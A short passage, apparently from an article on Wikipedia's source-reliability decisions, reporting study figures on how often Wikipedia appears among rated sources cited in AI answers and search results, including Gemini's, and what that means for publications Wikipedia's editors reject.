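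These decisions also affect AI systems indirectly. In the answers and search results that Zhang and colleagues collected, Wikipedia accounted for 32% of references to sites with a Media Bias/Fact Check rating, and 41% of those in Gemini's answers. A publication that Wikipedia's editors reject therefore loses one route into AI answers, even if no AI company uses the list directly.
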